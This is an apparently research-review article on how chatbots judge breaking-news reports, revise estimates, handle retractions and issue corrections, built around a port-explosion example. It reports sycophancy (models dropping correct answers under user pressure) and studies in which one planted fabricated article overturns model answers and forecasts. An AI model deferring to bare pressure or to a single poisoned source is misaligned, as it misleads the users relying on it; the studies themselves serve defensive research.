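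If chatbots lack a world model and rely on people to correct their mistakes, they should do badly on events too recent for anyone to have made corrections. Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots 150 new questions a day, mostly about stories less than a day old. No company could have prepared the answers by hand, yet the best chatbots got about 95% right. So chatbots don't have to fail on news, either because search makes up for a missing world model or because the models have something like one.

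The results with false details fit Marcus's view better, since a system with a coherent account of an event should notice when a question contradicts it. But Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false details and GPT-5 only 36%, and a limitation common to all language models wouldn't explain a gap that large.

Marcus is at least partly right about the patching. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those queries, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. His argument is a good explanation of why a model needs search to handle news, but it gives little reason to expect a model with search to fail.

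### Two tests with opposite verdicts

Two tests of how chatbots handle false claims came out two days apart in late August 2026. Full Fact concluded that people could not rely on chatbots to check facts, especially in breaking news. NPR, working with NewsGuard, reported that chatbots "did surprisingly well".

From February, Full Fact's reporters asked the chatbots a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The chatbots made 39 major errors, some of them shared by several chatbots. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met all three conditions.

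NPR's and Full Fact's results differ less than their verdicts. NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions each, and its success rate implies that about 45 of the 180 answers were failures, more than Full Fact listed in five months. NPR compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, whose first page of results failed more often. Full Fact judged whether the chatbots could replace a fact checker, and 45 failures in 180 answers would not meet that standard either.

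Accuracy also depends on when the question is asked. Full Fact first asked before it had published its own correction, and it recorded 33 of the 39 errors at that stage and six after publication. The false stories NPR used had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked them. In the first hours of most events, dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes under those conditions.

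The tests also used different material. Of Full Fact's 39 errors, 32 concerned a picture or video, such as a fake picture of an aircraft's cabin window. OpenAI pointed out that the chatbots had received links to social media posts, not the image files. Much of the test therefore measured whether a chatbot could identify an image it might not have been able to see. The timing of Full Fact's first round makes it the more realistic test for an unfolding event, but only NPR's design gives an error rate.

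A chatbot with web search still needs some way to judge what it finds. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled, to 35%.

### A procedure for judging a report

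The chatbot should start by checking when the event happened, when the page was first published, and when it was last changed. Search tools often show only the publication date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model ignores the listed date and judges each page's age from its text, because live blogs and some other pages keep changing under their original date. The system does this to keep later news out of a test, but a chatbot can use the same check to find out how old a claim is.

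The chatbot should then trace the claim to whoever made it first by opening the page that a story cites, since that page may not support the claim. NPR mentions a study of Google's AI summaries in which the cited sources did not support about one factual claim in nine. The chatbot should also check the web address. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit sometimes confused established newspapers with Russian imitations.

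Reports count as separate evidence only if they are independent, meaning that a mistake in one would not have caused the same mistake in the others. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) shows what happens when a model doesn't check for this. Asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, a model gave a probability of 0.15. After reading five fabricated articles about missing reserves, it gave 0.95. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 108, or roughly 2.5 for each article if all five were independent. A ratio of 2.5 would be modest for one real report. The larger mistake was counting it five times, since all the articles came from the same experimenters.

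A chatbot should next ask how the source could know the particular fact it is reporting, since an official title is not enough. A port authority knows whether the fire at its port is out but may not know why it started. A hospital can count the injured people it has admitted but not those at other hospitals.

Finally, the chatbot should look for a newer page that replaces the report. A second search for the claim together with "correction" or "retracted" is cheap, and so is a visit to the original outlet's current page. Suppose a user asks about the port at half past four, and the search returns four pages:

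| Page | Latest time on it | How the source knows | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outlet's report that the blast was deliberate | Noon | From an unnamed official | Nothing, because the outlet retracted it at four |
| Another outlet's version | 2 p.m. | From the first outlet | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Port authority's statement that the fire is under control | 3:30 p.m. | From its own fire crew | Strong evidence about the fire, none about the motive |
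| Live blog that opened at 11:20 | 4:10 p.m. | From the outlet's retraction notice | Shows that the noon report no longer stands |

The search engine may well list the two o'clock story first, because many people have read it. A chatbot that stopped at that story would report an attack, but if it finished the procedure, it would return the probability of an attack to 0.10 and could still state confidently that the fire was under control.

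The checks take time, so a chatbot should reserve them for the claims its answer depends on. They also won't catch everything. An hour after an explosion there may be only one source, and the chatbot should then hedge its answer and name that source.

### When a page contradicts stored knowledge

A model may read a new page that contradicts what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from a conflict between two retrieved pages or within the model's own memory. The model can fail by ignoring a true page or by believing a false one.

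Older experiments gave conflicting results about which fault is more common. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment, but followed it about 96% of the time in one from 2024. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to how the researchers made the documents. The 2021 researchers swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage alone, so the remaining details still pointed to the old answer. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout. News reports, true or false, are normally coherent in this way, so the 2024 result is probably the better guide to how models treat them.

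Some facts are still hard to correct with a new document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that the most consistent sign a document would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact tends to change over time. Those are the facts for which a model most needs new documents. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when they are unsure. The name of a sitting president is both well known and likely to change, so it is hard to correct for both reasons.

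Commercial chatbots seem to override the evidence they retrieve only rarely. Suzgun and colleagues found 123 such errors in 12,600 answers, or about 1%. The rate might be higher for events as surprising as the capture of a president, which probably few of their questions involved.

By contrast, when an event is new, such as the port explosion, the model has no stored answer to favor over the reports, and the main danger is that it will believe them too readily. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles and asked models questions that only those articles could answer. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It made barely more search and reading calls per question (6.6, compared with 6.5 without the false article), and models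 remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

The people could succeed because true claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false one usually appeared in only one. In a real search, a model may know which publishers are reliable, an advantage this test removed. The models tested are also old now, and Shah and Ozgur did not instruct them to check sources.

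More recent models have a similar weakness. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on forecasts about share prices, politics, sport and the economy. They placed one fabricated news article above four genuine passages. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% of those about shares and 74% of the rest switched to the article's side. A genuine article in the same position changed far fewer forecasts, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers wrote each fabricated article to bear directly on its question. A true report of equally important news should change a forecast too. The models' mistake was to give a single unconfirmed report so much weight.

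When Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models instead flagged too much. They flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98/0.46, or about 2.1. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, a flag raises the probability that an article is fabricated from 1% to about 2%. A chatbot that discarded every flagged page would lose almost half of the genuine news.

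The models did much better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time. Chatbots don't get that hint in practice, but the result suggests that they should judge reports side by side instead of one at a time.

Detecting a weak source also doesn't help unless it changes the forecast. One of the forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt has ten agents that search separately and a supervisor that reviews their forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor flagged that the event rested on one report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A better rule would directly reduce the weight of a report that the supervisor flags.

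A model can avoid both faults by treating its stored answer as another report, with its own date and some chance of being out of date. Suppose the model's information is 14 months old and a news agency reports that an office has a new holder. By the earlier estimate, the chance that the office has changed hands is 0.25. If the agency is 50 times as likely to report a change when it has happened as when it hasn't, that chance rises to 0.94, and the model should give the new name. If the same claim came from an unknown website that was only twice as likely to make it when true, the chance would rise only to 0.40.

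If the news agency reported instead that a country had moved its capital, the prior would be about 0.006, and a ratio of 50 would raise the credence to only 0.23. The model should then look for the government's own announcement rather than dismiss the report or repeat it as fact. If the move were real, the announcement would be easy to find.

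## Revising and correcting earlier answers

A model that has found a trustworthy new report still has to change its answer by the right amount. In the port example, Bayes' rule gives that amount because the example supplies the likelihood ratios. Real news doesn't come with likelihood ratios, so researchers have used other standards, including the forecasts of large groups of people, medical measurements altered in a known direction, and coin tosses.

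### How far models move when evidence arrives

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models with the crowd on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and change their forecasts as news comes in. Their test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated each substantial user comment as a sign that something had happened, searched the previous week's news, and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and an article. For each pair, a model gives a probability as of the day the question opened, then reads a snippet of the article and gives another probability as of the day of the news.

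The crowd's forecast serves as the reference credence, meaning the credence that the evidence available at that moment supports. The final outcome would be a worse standard for judging a single step, because a model that jumps to 100% when the evidence supports 60% has made a mistake even if the event later happens.

Direction and size get separate scores. For direction, the researchers label every change as up, down or still, and changes below a small threshold count as still. Directional agreement is the share of pairs in which the model and the crowd get the same label. For size, they average the squared difference between the two changes:

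size error = average of (model's change − crowd's change)²

Suppose a headline moves the crowd's forecast from 0.55 to 0.70 and a model's from 0.55 to 0.60. Both forecasts move in the same direction, and the squared error in the size of the model's change is (0.05 − 0.15)² = 0.01. A second measure divides each change by the average of the probabilities before and after it, so a move from 0.02 to 0.04 counts for much more than one from 0.50 to 0.52.

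Six models gave confidence ratings on a ten-point scale, and their directional agreement with the crowd ranged from 0.22 to 0.35. Picking labels at random would score 0.33, so most did worse than chance. The size errors of 0.023 to 0.027 correspond to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points between the model's change and the crowd's. On average, every model was further from the crowd after the news than before it. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The best model then agreed with the crowd almost half the time.

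Yuan and colleagues conclude that models move too little, but their design leaves room for doubt. The crowd had reacted to everything since the question opened, while the model saw one news snippet. Missing news is not the whole explanation, though, because showing the two larger reasoning models all the snippets in order lowered their agreement with the crowd. The ten-point scale also can't register a change of three percentage points. The researchers rescaled the crowd's forecasts so that certainty became 0.73, which meant that a crowd moving from 0.5 to 0.9 counted as moving only 0.20. A model that copied the crowd's original forecasts exactly would lose points for the size of its changes. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

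Medical records allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can change a measurement and know which way the answer should go. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They held the model's previous estimate fixed and made the patient's breathing data better or worse to three different degrees. The average estimate changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

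| Strength of the new evidence | Patient getting worse | Patient getting better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 |

Estimates moved in the right direction in 87% to almost 100% of cases, and they moved further when the evidence was stronger. Adding irrelevant information did not change them. Repeating known information left the estimate unchanged 97% of the time. A model should likewise keep its estimate the same when it reads five copies of one story about a port.

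Bad news moved the estimates more than good news did, partly because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang allowed for this, the asymmetry reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence. Some asymmetry could be correct, because equal changes in a measurement can have different likelihood ratios. But if good and bad news were equally likely, the estimates of a model with these averages would rise on average, which violates the martingale property. A doctor can err on the side of caution when choosing a treatment, but needs an undistorted estimate to do so.

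The model's earlier estimate also affected the new one. With the patient's current data unchanged, the model's new estimate was 26 points higher when it was told that it had previously estimated 90% than when it was told 10%. Some influence is appropriate if the earlier estimate drew on information missing from the current data. In ordinary use, though, seeing its previous estimate made the main model less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang compared.

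The controlled tests appear to come from that one small model, Qwen3-8B, which already estimated risk poorly. Given one record that ended in ventilation and one that did not, it rated the first as riskier only about 55% of the time. The tests are good evidence that a model can react in proportion to evidence, but weaker evidence that other models share this one's bias towards bad news.

### The same estimate can respond differently

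Coin tosses have an exact answer. Someone who starts with no view about a coin, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should expect heads next with this probability:

P(heads) = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty would both put the chance of heads at 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51, because the second has more evidence for the original estimate.

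Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this hidden quantity, which they call a belief's weight, as the number of new tosses that would count as much as the belief. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either listed one by one or summarised as a count, followed by 16 new tosses. The weight should have been 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were listed and from 9 to 151 when they were summarised. The models had between 8 and 397 billion parameters, and the largest came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

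Six of the models allowed a more direct comparison because the written-out record and the count had led to nearly the same estimate. In five of the six, the same 16 tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate based on the count moved more in four models, and the estimate based on the written-out record moved more in one, so a developer cannot fix the problem with a single correction factor.

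Reasoning helped a great deal. When three of the models first wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, they weighted the 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, whether they saw a count or the full record. If a model miscounted, its answer reflected the error. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave a count only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

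Li and colleagues infer that these models estimate the evidence behind a belief afresh from whatever text they can see, rather than keeping a running tally. News is much messier than coin tosses, but the finding is directly relevant to chatbots that summarize long conversations. A summary of the port case should therefore mention the single unnamed official as well as the 30% estimate.

### Why the results disagree

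Yuan and colleagues found that models revised their beliefs too little. Zeng and Zhang found large revisions in the right direction, and in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests one fabricated article was usually enough to overturn a forecast. Much of this difference probably depends on how directly the evidence bears on the question. A headline may be only loosely related to a forecast, and the model has to work out the connection. Breathing data bear directly on whether a patient needs a ventilator, and the fabricated articles were just as direct about the questions being forecast.

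The tests also use different standards. EvolveCast penalizes a model for every departure from the crowd, whereas the clinical tests establish which way an estimate should move but not how far. A model that behaves consistently could therefore appear to revise too little on one and too much on the other.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a test in which a later premise may or may not undermine a conclusion that a model has already drawn. For example, someone who learns that the ferry sails whenever the port is open, and that the port is open, will conclude that it sails. Learning that it also needs a crew should make them less sure. About 30 models generally did badly, and those that were good at changing their conclusions often did worse when no change was needed, which suggests that the problem is more than stubbornness. Developers have long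 since replaced those models, but the same trade-off has appeared repeatedly in newer ones.

### When a source withdraws its report

A retraction calls for care because it removes a reason for a belief without necessarily making the belief false. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how models handle this by having them choose among three candidates. The model must pick the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority. If B also has the highest score, the answer should stay the same, and otherwise it should change.

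They ran ten open-weight models on this task and on three established sets of reasoning problems. The table gives average accuracy for immediate answers before the slash, and for answers that follow a short written explanation after the slash.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
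| Following a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| Logic with stated rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

Every model first answered the candidate task correctly, but in more than half of the immediate answers the models then abandoned B even though it was still correct. They seem to have rejected the conclusion because one reason for it was withdrawn. The logic tasks show the same pattern, although the models often got those wrong even before the withdrawal. Only bAbI showed the opposite pattern, and a short explanation removed the difference there.

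In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 points on average. Training on the task helped much more, as the next section describes.

In the port example, a model with this fault would conclude from the outlet's retraction that the event was an accident. The retraction only justifies returning to the earlier credence of 0.10. If one of the later outlets had its own official source, the credence should stay above 0.10. If that remaining evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds would be 2/9 and the credence 0.18.

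People tend to make the opposite mistake and keep relying on a report when they reason about an event, even after they have read and understood its retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied its sources in a 1994 paper, which *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites.

The contrast may be partly due to differences between the tests. Park and colleagues told the models outright to withdraw a statement and then asked the same question again, which draws attention to the withdrawal. The continued influence effect concerns later inferences, which the old report can affect without anyone noticing. A model could make both mistakes at once, dropping the claim that the explosion was deliberate but still mentioning, three answers later, the militant group that the retracted story had blamed. After a retraction, a developer should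 therefore check what a model says about related questions as well as the claim itself.

### Evidence and pressure from users

New information may also come from the user, sometimes only as disagreement. An objection is usually weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 45% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a mistake, so a model's confidence in its answer should fall from 90% to about 86%. If the user objects again, the ratio for the second objection is close to 1, because people who have objected once tend to insist whether or not they are right.

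A user who cites a dated source gives the model better evidence. Suppose that at 2:30 someone tells the model that the port authority announced at 2:20 that police had found a bomb. If the model can search, it should first look for the announcement, because a cited source may be fraudulent, as the article about the Bondi Beach attack was. If it can't search, it has to judge how much more likely a user is to say this when it is true than when it is not. If the user is five times as likely to say it when it is true, the credence that the explosion was deliberate would rise from 0.31 to 0.69, and the answer should make clear that it depends on the user's account.

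*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns the distinction into two requirements. Pressure independence means that a model gives the same answers whether or not someone claiming authority pressures it. Evidence responsiveness means that its answers change when the supporting text changes. A model that never changes its answers satisfies the first requirement but is useless for news. The definitions are a little crude, since they don't require a change of the right size and they give no weight to an authority's word, even when it is good evidence, such as a harbour master's word on whether the port is open.

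Small models can give too much weight to a user's bare opinion and too little to evidence that a user passes on. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up 17% to 74% of their correct answers. When the models had answered wrongly, they corrected themselves 54% to 64% of the time if the researchers supplied a reference note, but only 40% to 56% of the time if the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

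Commercial models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user, and how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the trustworthy source 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 followed them 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 rejected answers from trustworthy sources almost as often as answers from users, so a test that included only users would make its firmness look like a strength.

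System prompts that told models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept good sources. Shapira and colleagues argue that both habits come from one general process of taking in new text, which gives too much weight to a user's claim. They found that a false claim swayed models about as much when the models were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. If models were mainly trying to please the user, the claim should have swayed them less in that case. Evaluations should therefore measure deference to users and acceptance of good sources together, because a lower rate of agreement with users can hide a general resistance to new information.

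Models also yield more easily when a claim is harder to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost never gave up simple, well-established facts through three rounds of pressure. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. A belief about an unfolding event usually depends on several reports, their times and their links to one another, so models are likely to give it up more easily than a simple fact. Writing out the chain of evidence before replying to an objection may help, since the model would have less to work out at once.

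Questioning a model's answer without making a claim has less effect than asserting something false. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false assertion changed 15% to 34%. Models can also treat repetition as agreement. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), showing a wrong answer once more, with no speaker, swayed a model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker endorsed it. After abandoning a correct answer, models gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so a confident tone after a change of answer doesn't show that the model had a good reason to change it.

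### Holding on too long

Models can also keep an answer that the evidence has refuted. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while the researchers revealed clues one at a time. After a clue ruled out their previous answer, 14 open-weight models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time. Four commercial models did so 15% to 29% of the time, and only 39% to 62% of their new answers fitted the clues.

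*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models both cave in to users and cling to refuted answers. Experimenters can ask a language model how confident it is in an answer while hiding that the model gave it, which they can't do with a person. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were more confident in an answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see that it was their own. They also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that violates Bayes' rule. A model may therefore resist subtle evidence against its answer but overreact when someone openly disagrees.

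Whether a model takes back a mistake also seems to depend on an internal signal that the answer is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes experiments that strengthened or weakened this signal by altering a model's internal activity. Without this change, Llama 3.1-8B stopped writing right after its answer 74% of the time on one set of questions. It stopped there 99% of the time when the signal was strengthened and almost never when it was weakened. Stopping there leaves the model no chance to notice the mistake, so a developer could have it continue and check its answer.

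Given these experiments and the clinical one, the system should hide the model's old answer while working out the new credence from the evidence, and bring it back only to check whether it needs correcting. In *The Cost of Conversation*, removing or masking a model's earlier replies helped three of the models about as much as having a user point out every wrong reply. Earlier replies may contain evidence that appears nowhere else, so the system needs to save that evidence separately before hiding them.

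### Keeping each claim with its source

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERASE, a system for storing news without keeping outdated facts. It is meant to fix a weakness of ordinary retrieval, which adds new documents to a collection but leaves the outdated ones in place. After Elizabeth II died, such a collection could still return a page naming her as Scotland's head of state.

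ERASE stores short factual statements, each with a history of the times at which it was known to be true or false. When an article arrives, the system finds the stored facts closest to it in meaning. A language model classifies each of these facts as supported by the article, unaffected by it or made false by it. The system then tries to rewrite the false ones, for example by changing "Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland" to a statement about Charles III. Last, it adds any new facts from the article.

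ERASE scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral-8x7B, and 6 to 10 points higher with Llama 3-8B, on questions about a stream of news and about simulated conversations. It also helped with questions about the past. When asked at the end of the news stream what had been true at the start, Mixtral answered 64.8% correctly with ERASE and 58.2% without it.

The gains vanished when one change implied another. If Bob moves from Microsoft to Google, his colleagues change too, even if nobody mentions them. After one such change, Mixtral answered about 20% of questions about the implied changes correctly with either system, compared with 43% when it could read the whole conversation. In many failures, the system missed some of the facts that needed changing, because a search for similar wording does not find everything that depends on a claim.

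ERASE also cannot properly handle a retraction. It can support a fact, leave it unchanged or mark it false, but it cannot record that there is no longer a reason to believe it. If the system marked the port claim false at four o'clock, its history would read as though the explosion had been deliberate until then. The design suits updates, where the world has changed, better than revisions, where the earlier belief was mistaken or has lost its support. Storing each fact's source, and a credence instead of a true-or-false label, would solve much of this problem.

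*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evidence for rules that software agents learn as they explore simulated environments, such as which key opens a door. A rule can guide the agent's plans only after separate episodes, objects and tests support it, and the event that first suggested the rule is never enough by itself. A counterexample narrows the rule to the conditions that its remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops guiding plans, but its record is kept so that later evidence can restore it.

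In one environment, the researchers secretly changed the key halfway through. EvoBelief completed 62% of the tasks before the change and 95% after it, while a variant that could not use learned rules completed none. In a harder-to-open version of the environment, EvoBelief went from 78% to 82%. This kind of recovery isn't possible with news, because nobody can repeat the port explosion the way an agent can try a door again. The requirement of independent support still applies to news.

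Other researchers have returned to reason maintenance, an older technique that links each conclusion to its justifications. *PACMI* (2026) applies it to an agent's written memories, so that a failed premise invalidates whatever depends on it. Human annotators supplied the links in its tests, and getting a model to find them in ordinary text remains unsolved. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has the agent record its reasons for each verdict as it reaches it. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer checks, provided that the agent had recorded its reasons.

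For the port, a system could keep a record like this one:

| Label | Claim | Time | Rests on | Answers that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An unnamed official called the explosion deliberate | Noon | First outlet | 12:15 and 2:15 |
| B | Five more outlets have the story | 2 p.m. | A | 2:15 |
| C | About nine in ten such explosions are accidents | Before the event | Past accident records | All answers about the cause |
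| D | The fire is under control | 3:30 p.m. | Port authority's fire crew | An answer at 3:45 about the fire |

When the first outlet retracts its report, the system marks A as withdrawn and follows the links to whatever depends on it. B no longer supports anything, and the answers at 12:15 and 2:15 need to be reviewed. C and D stay because they don't depend on A. The model then recalculates the credence from the remaining evidence and gets 0.10. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the version of each source and any outstanding checks. Versions matter for live blogs because a claim can be removed from them without notice.

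Many changes arrive without a retraction notice, so the system also has to infer which old claims a new report affects. *TRACE* (2026) handles this in two steps. One model proposes old statements that a new one might undermine, and another checks whether treating the old statement as current would really conflict with the new evidence. A change of destination might cancel a travel plan, for example, but a conversation about trains would not, even though the topic is related. Both steps rely on a model's judgement and will miss some connections, but flagging an answer for review takes little work, so the first step can flag more than necessary.

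### What a correction should contain

A good correction says what the model said before, what people now know, what changed in between, and which other answers or decisions the change affects. After the retraction, and before the investigators' finding, the model could write:

> I'm correcting my answers at 12:15 and 2:15, where I said there was about a 30% chance that the explosion was deliberate. That estimate relied on one outlet's report, which the outlet retracted at 4:00 because the official it quoted doesn't exist. The five later stories were all based on the same report. An accident now looks about 90% likely, but as of 4:20 nobody has established the cause. If you changed your plans because of a possible attack, the retracted report is no longer a reason to do so. The port authority said at 3:30 that the fire was still under control.

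The old estimate comes first so that the user can match the correction to what they read. The correction mentions the five later stories because a user who remembers six headlines might otherwise think that five remain. It ends with what the retraction doesn't change. Without that, a user might discard everything the model had said that day, roughly as Park and colleagues' models did with their own conclusions.

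This correction contains no apology because the earlier answers were reasonable. They gave a 30% chance, named the weakness of the source and turned out to rest on an invented official. The overconfident answer from the earlier section needs a different opening:

> I was wrong to say that officials had confirmed an attack. One outlet had quoted a single unnamed official, and nobody had confirmed it.

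The outlet's retraction does not excuse the model's error, since its answer misdescribed the report as originally published. A model that blames the outlet for both the report's error and its own would lead the user to trust its summaries of other reports too much.

When only the situation has changed, the model need only give the newer information, for example, "The port was closed when you asked at noon, and it reopened at six." If the model can't tell whether a higher casualty figure reflects more deaths or a better count, it should say so.

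A shift in an estimate from 31% to 28% affects almost nobody, and frequent corrections for changes that small would teach people to ignore them. A reasonable rule is to correct an answer when the change could alter a decision, when a source named in the answer has withdrawn its claim, or when the answer accused someone. An accusation should be corrected even if the user seems to have lost interest, because the correction still matters to the person accused.

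A correction needs checking against the evidence, like any other answer. Full Fact found that Grok removed one false statement about New York's mayor and added another. Changing only the sentences that depend on the withdrawn claim reduces the risk of adding new errors.

### Users who have left

All of this assumes the user is still in the conversation. Most people who asked about the port at noon will have closed it by four, and the model cannot reach them because it produces text only when software runs it. Any later correction has to come from the product around the model.

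If the company stores conversations with a record of the sources used, its software can find answers that relied on the retracted report and place a notice above each one, which users would see if they came back. The chatbot could also mention the correction the next time the same person asked about the port, if it has some memory across conversations. Neither method helps people who never return. The company could send them a notification, which seems justified when an answer concerned someone's safety or named a suspect, but excessive for most other news.

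Such a system requires a company to keep a searchable record of what people asked and what it told them, which some users will not want, especially on political or medical subjects. Users could instead agree to follow a particular event, and the company could delete the record once the story had settled. When another business runs the model inside its own software, that business may hold the conversations, and then only it could send the notices.

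A correction notice will not reach people who see the wrong answer in a screenshot, in a group chat, or in posts like those that spread the wrong name in the Kirk case. A public page of corrections would at least give people something to link to and other chatbots a better page to find.

A model can most reliably protect readers from outdated information in its first answer, before anyone knows whether that answer will need correcting. If the answer includes "one outlet reported at noon, citing an unnamed official," anyone who sees it later can tell that the claim was provisional. If more news is likely soon, the model can add when to check again, such as after the interior ministry's statement at three.

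## Training the behaviour

The record of sources in the port example is stored in software outside the model. The model's weights determine how much its answer changes when it reads that record, and a developer can change those weights through further training. That training needs examples in which a belief changes by the right amount when new evidence arrives and stays the same when a report adds no new evidence.

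### Replaying an archived event

A developer can make training examples from an event whose outcome is now known. Software shows the model reports about the event in their original order, stopping at several points to ask for an answer based only on what was available by then. It hides the outcome until the model has answered, then uses it to grade the answer.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an environment of this kind from 1,568 events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news, and 18.8 million dated news articles. Their procedure has four steps:

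1. Choose the events. They kept events that stayed open for more than a week, attracted steady betting and had enough press coverage. They dropped those whose outcome the market already treated as nearly certain.
2. Choose the dates. An event with *n* usable days gets about √*n* dates, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10, so that long events don't dominate the data. The procedure favours days when the betting odds moved or more news appeared than usual.
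3. Hide the future. Each search covers only articles dated on or before the chosen day. An article with too early a date would reveal later news, so the dates come from each page's own publication or modification record where it has one.
4. Separate training from testing by whole events. The training events opened and closed before March 2026, and the test events between March and May. If the same event supplied both, the model could learn its outcome in training and repeat it in the test.

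The outcome can leak in other ways. It may appear in the model's original training text, so *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a model released in July 2025 and trained it only on forecasts dated from August 2025 onwards. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write about 52,000 training questions from 248,000 news articles. More than 40% of the questions initially selected revealed the answer, and training on the uncorrected questions made the model's forecasts worse.

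Betting markets favour events with a clear end and plenty of attention. They supply few retractions and no users who insist on being right, so a developer has to construct those examples. For the port, a useful set would include these:

| What the model reads | Right response | Fault the example prevents |
|---|---|---|
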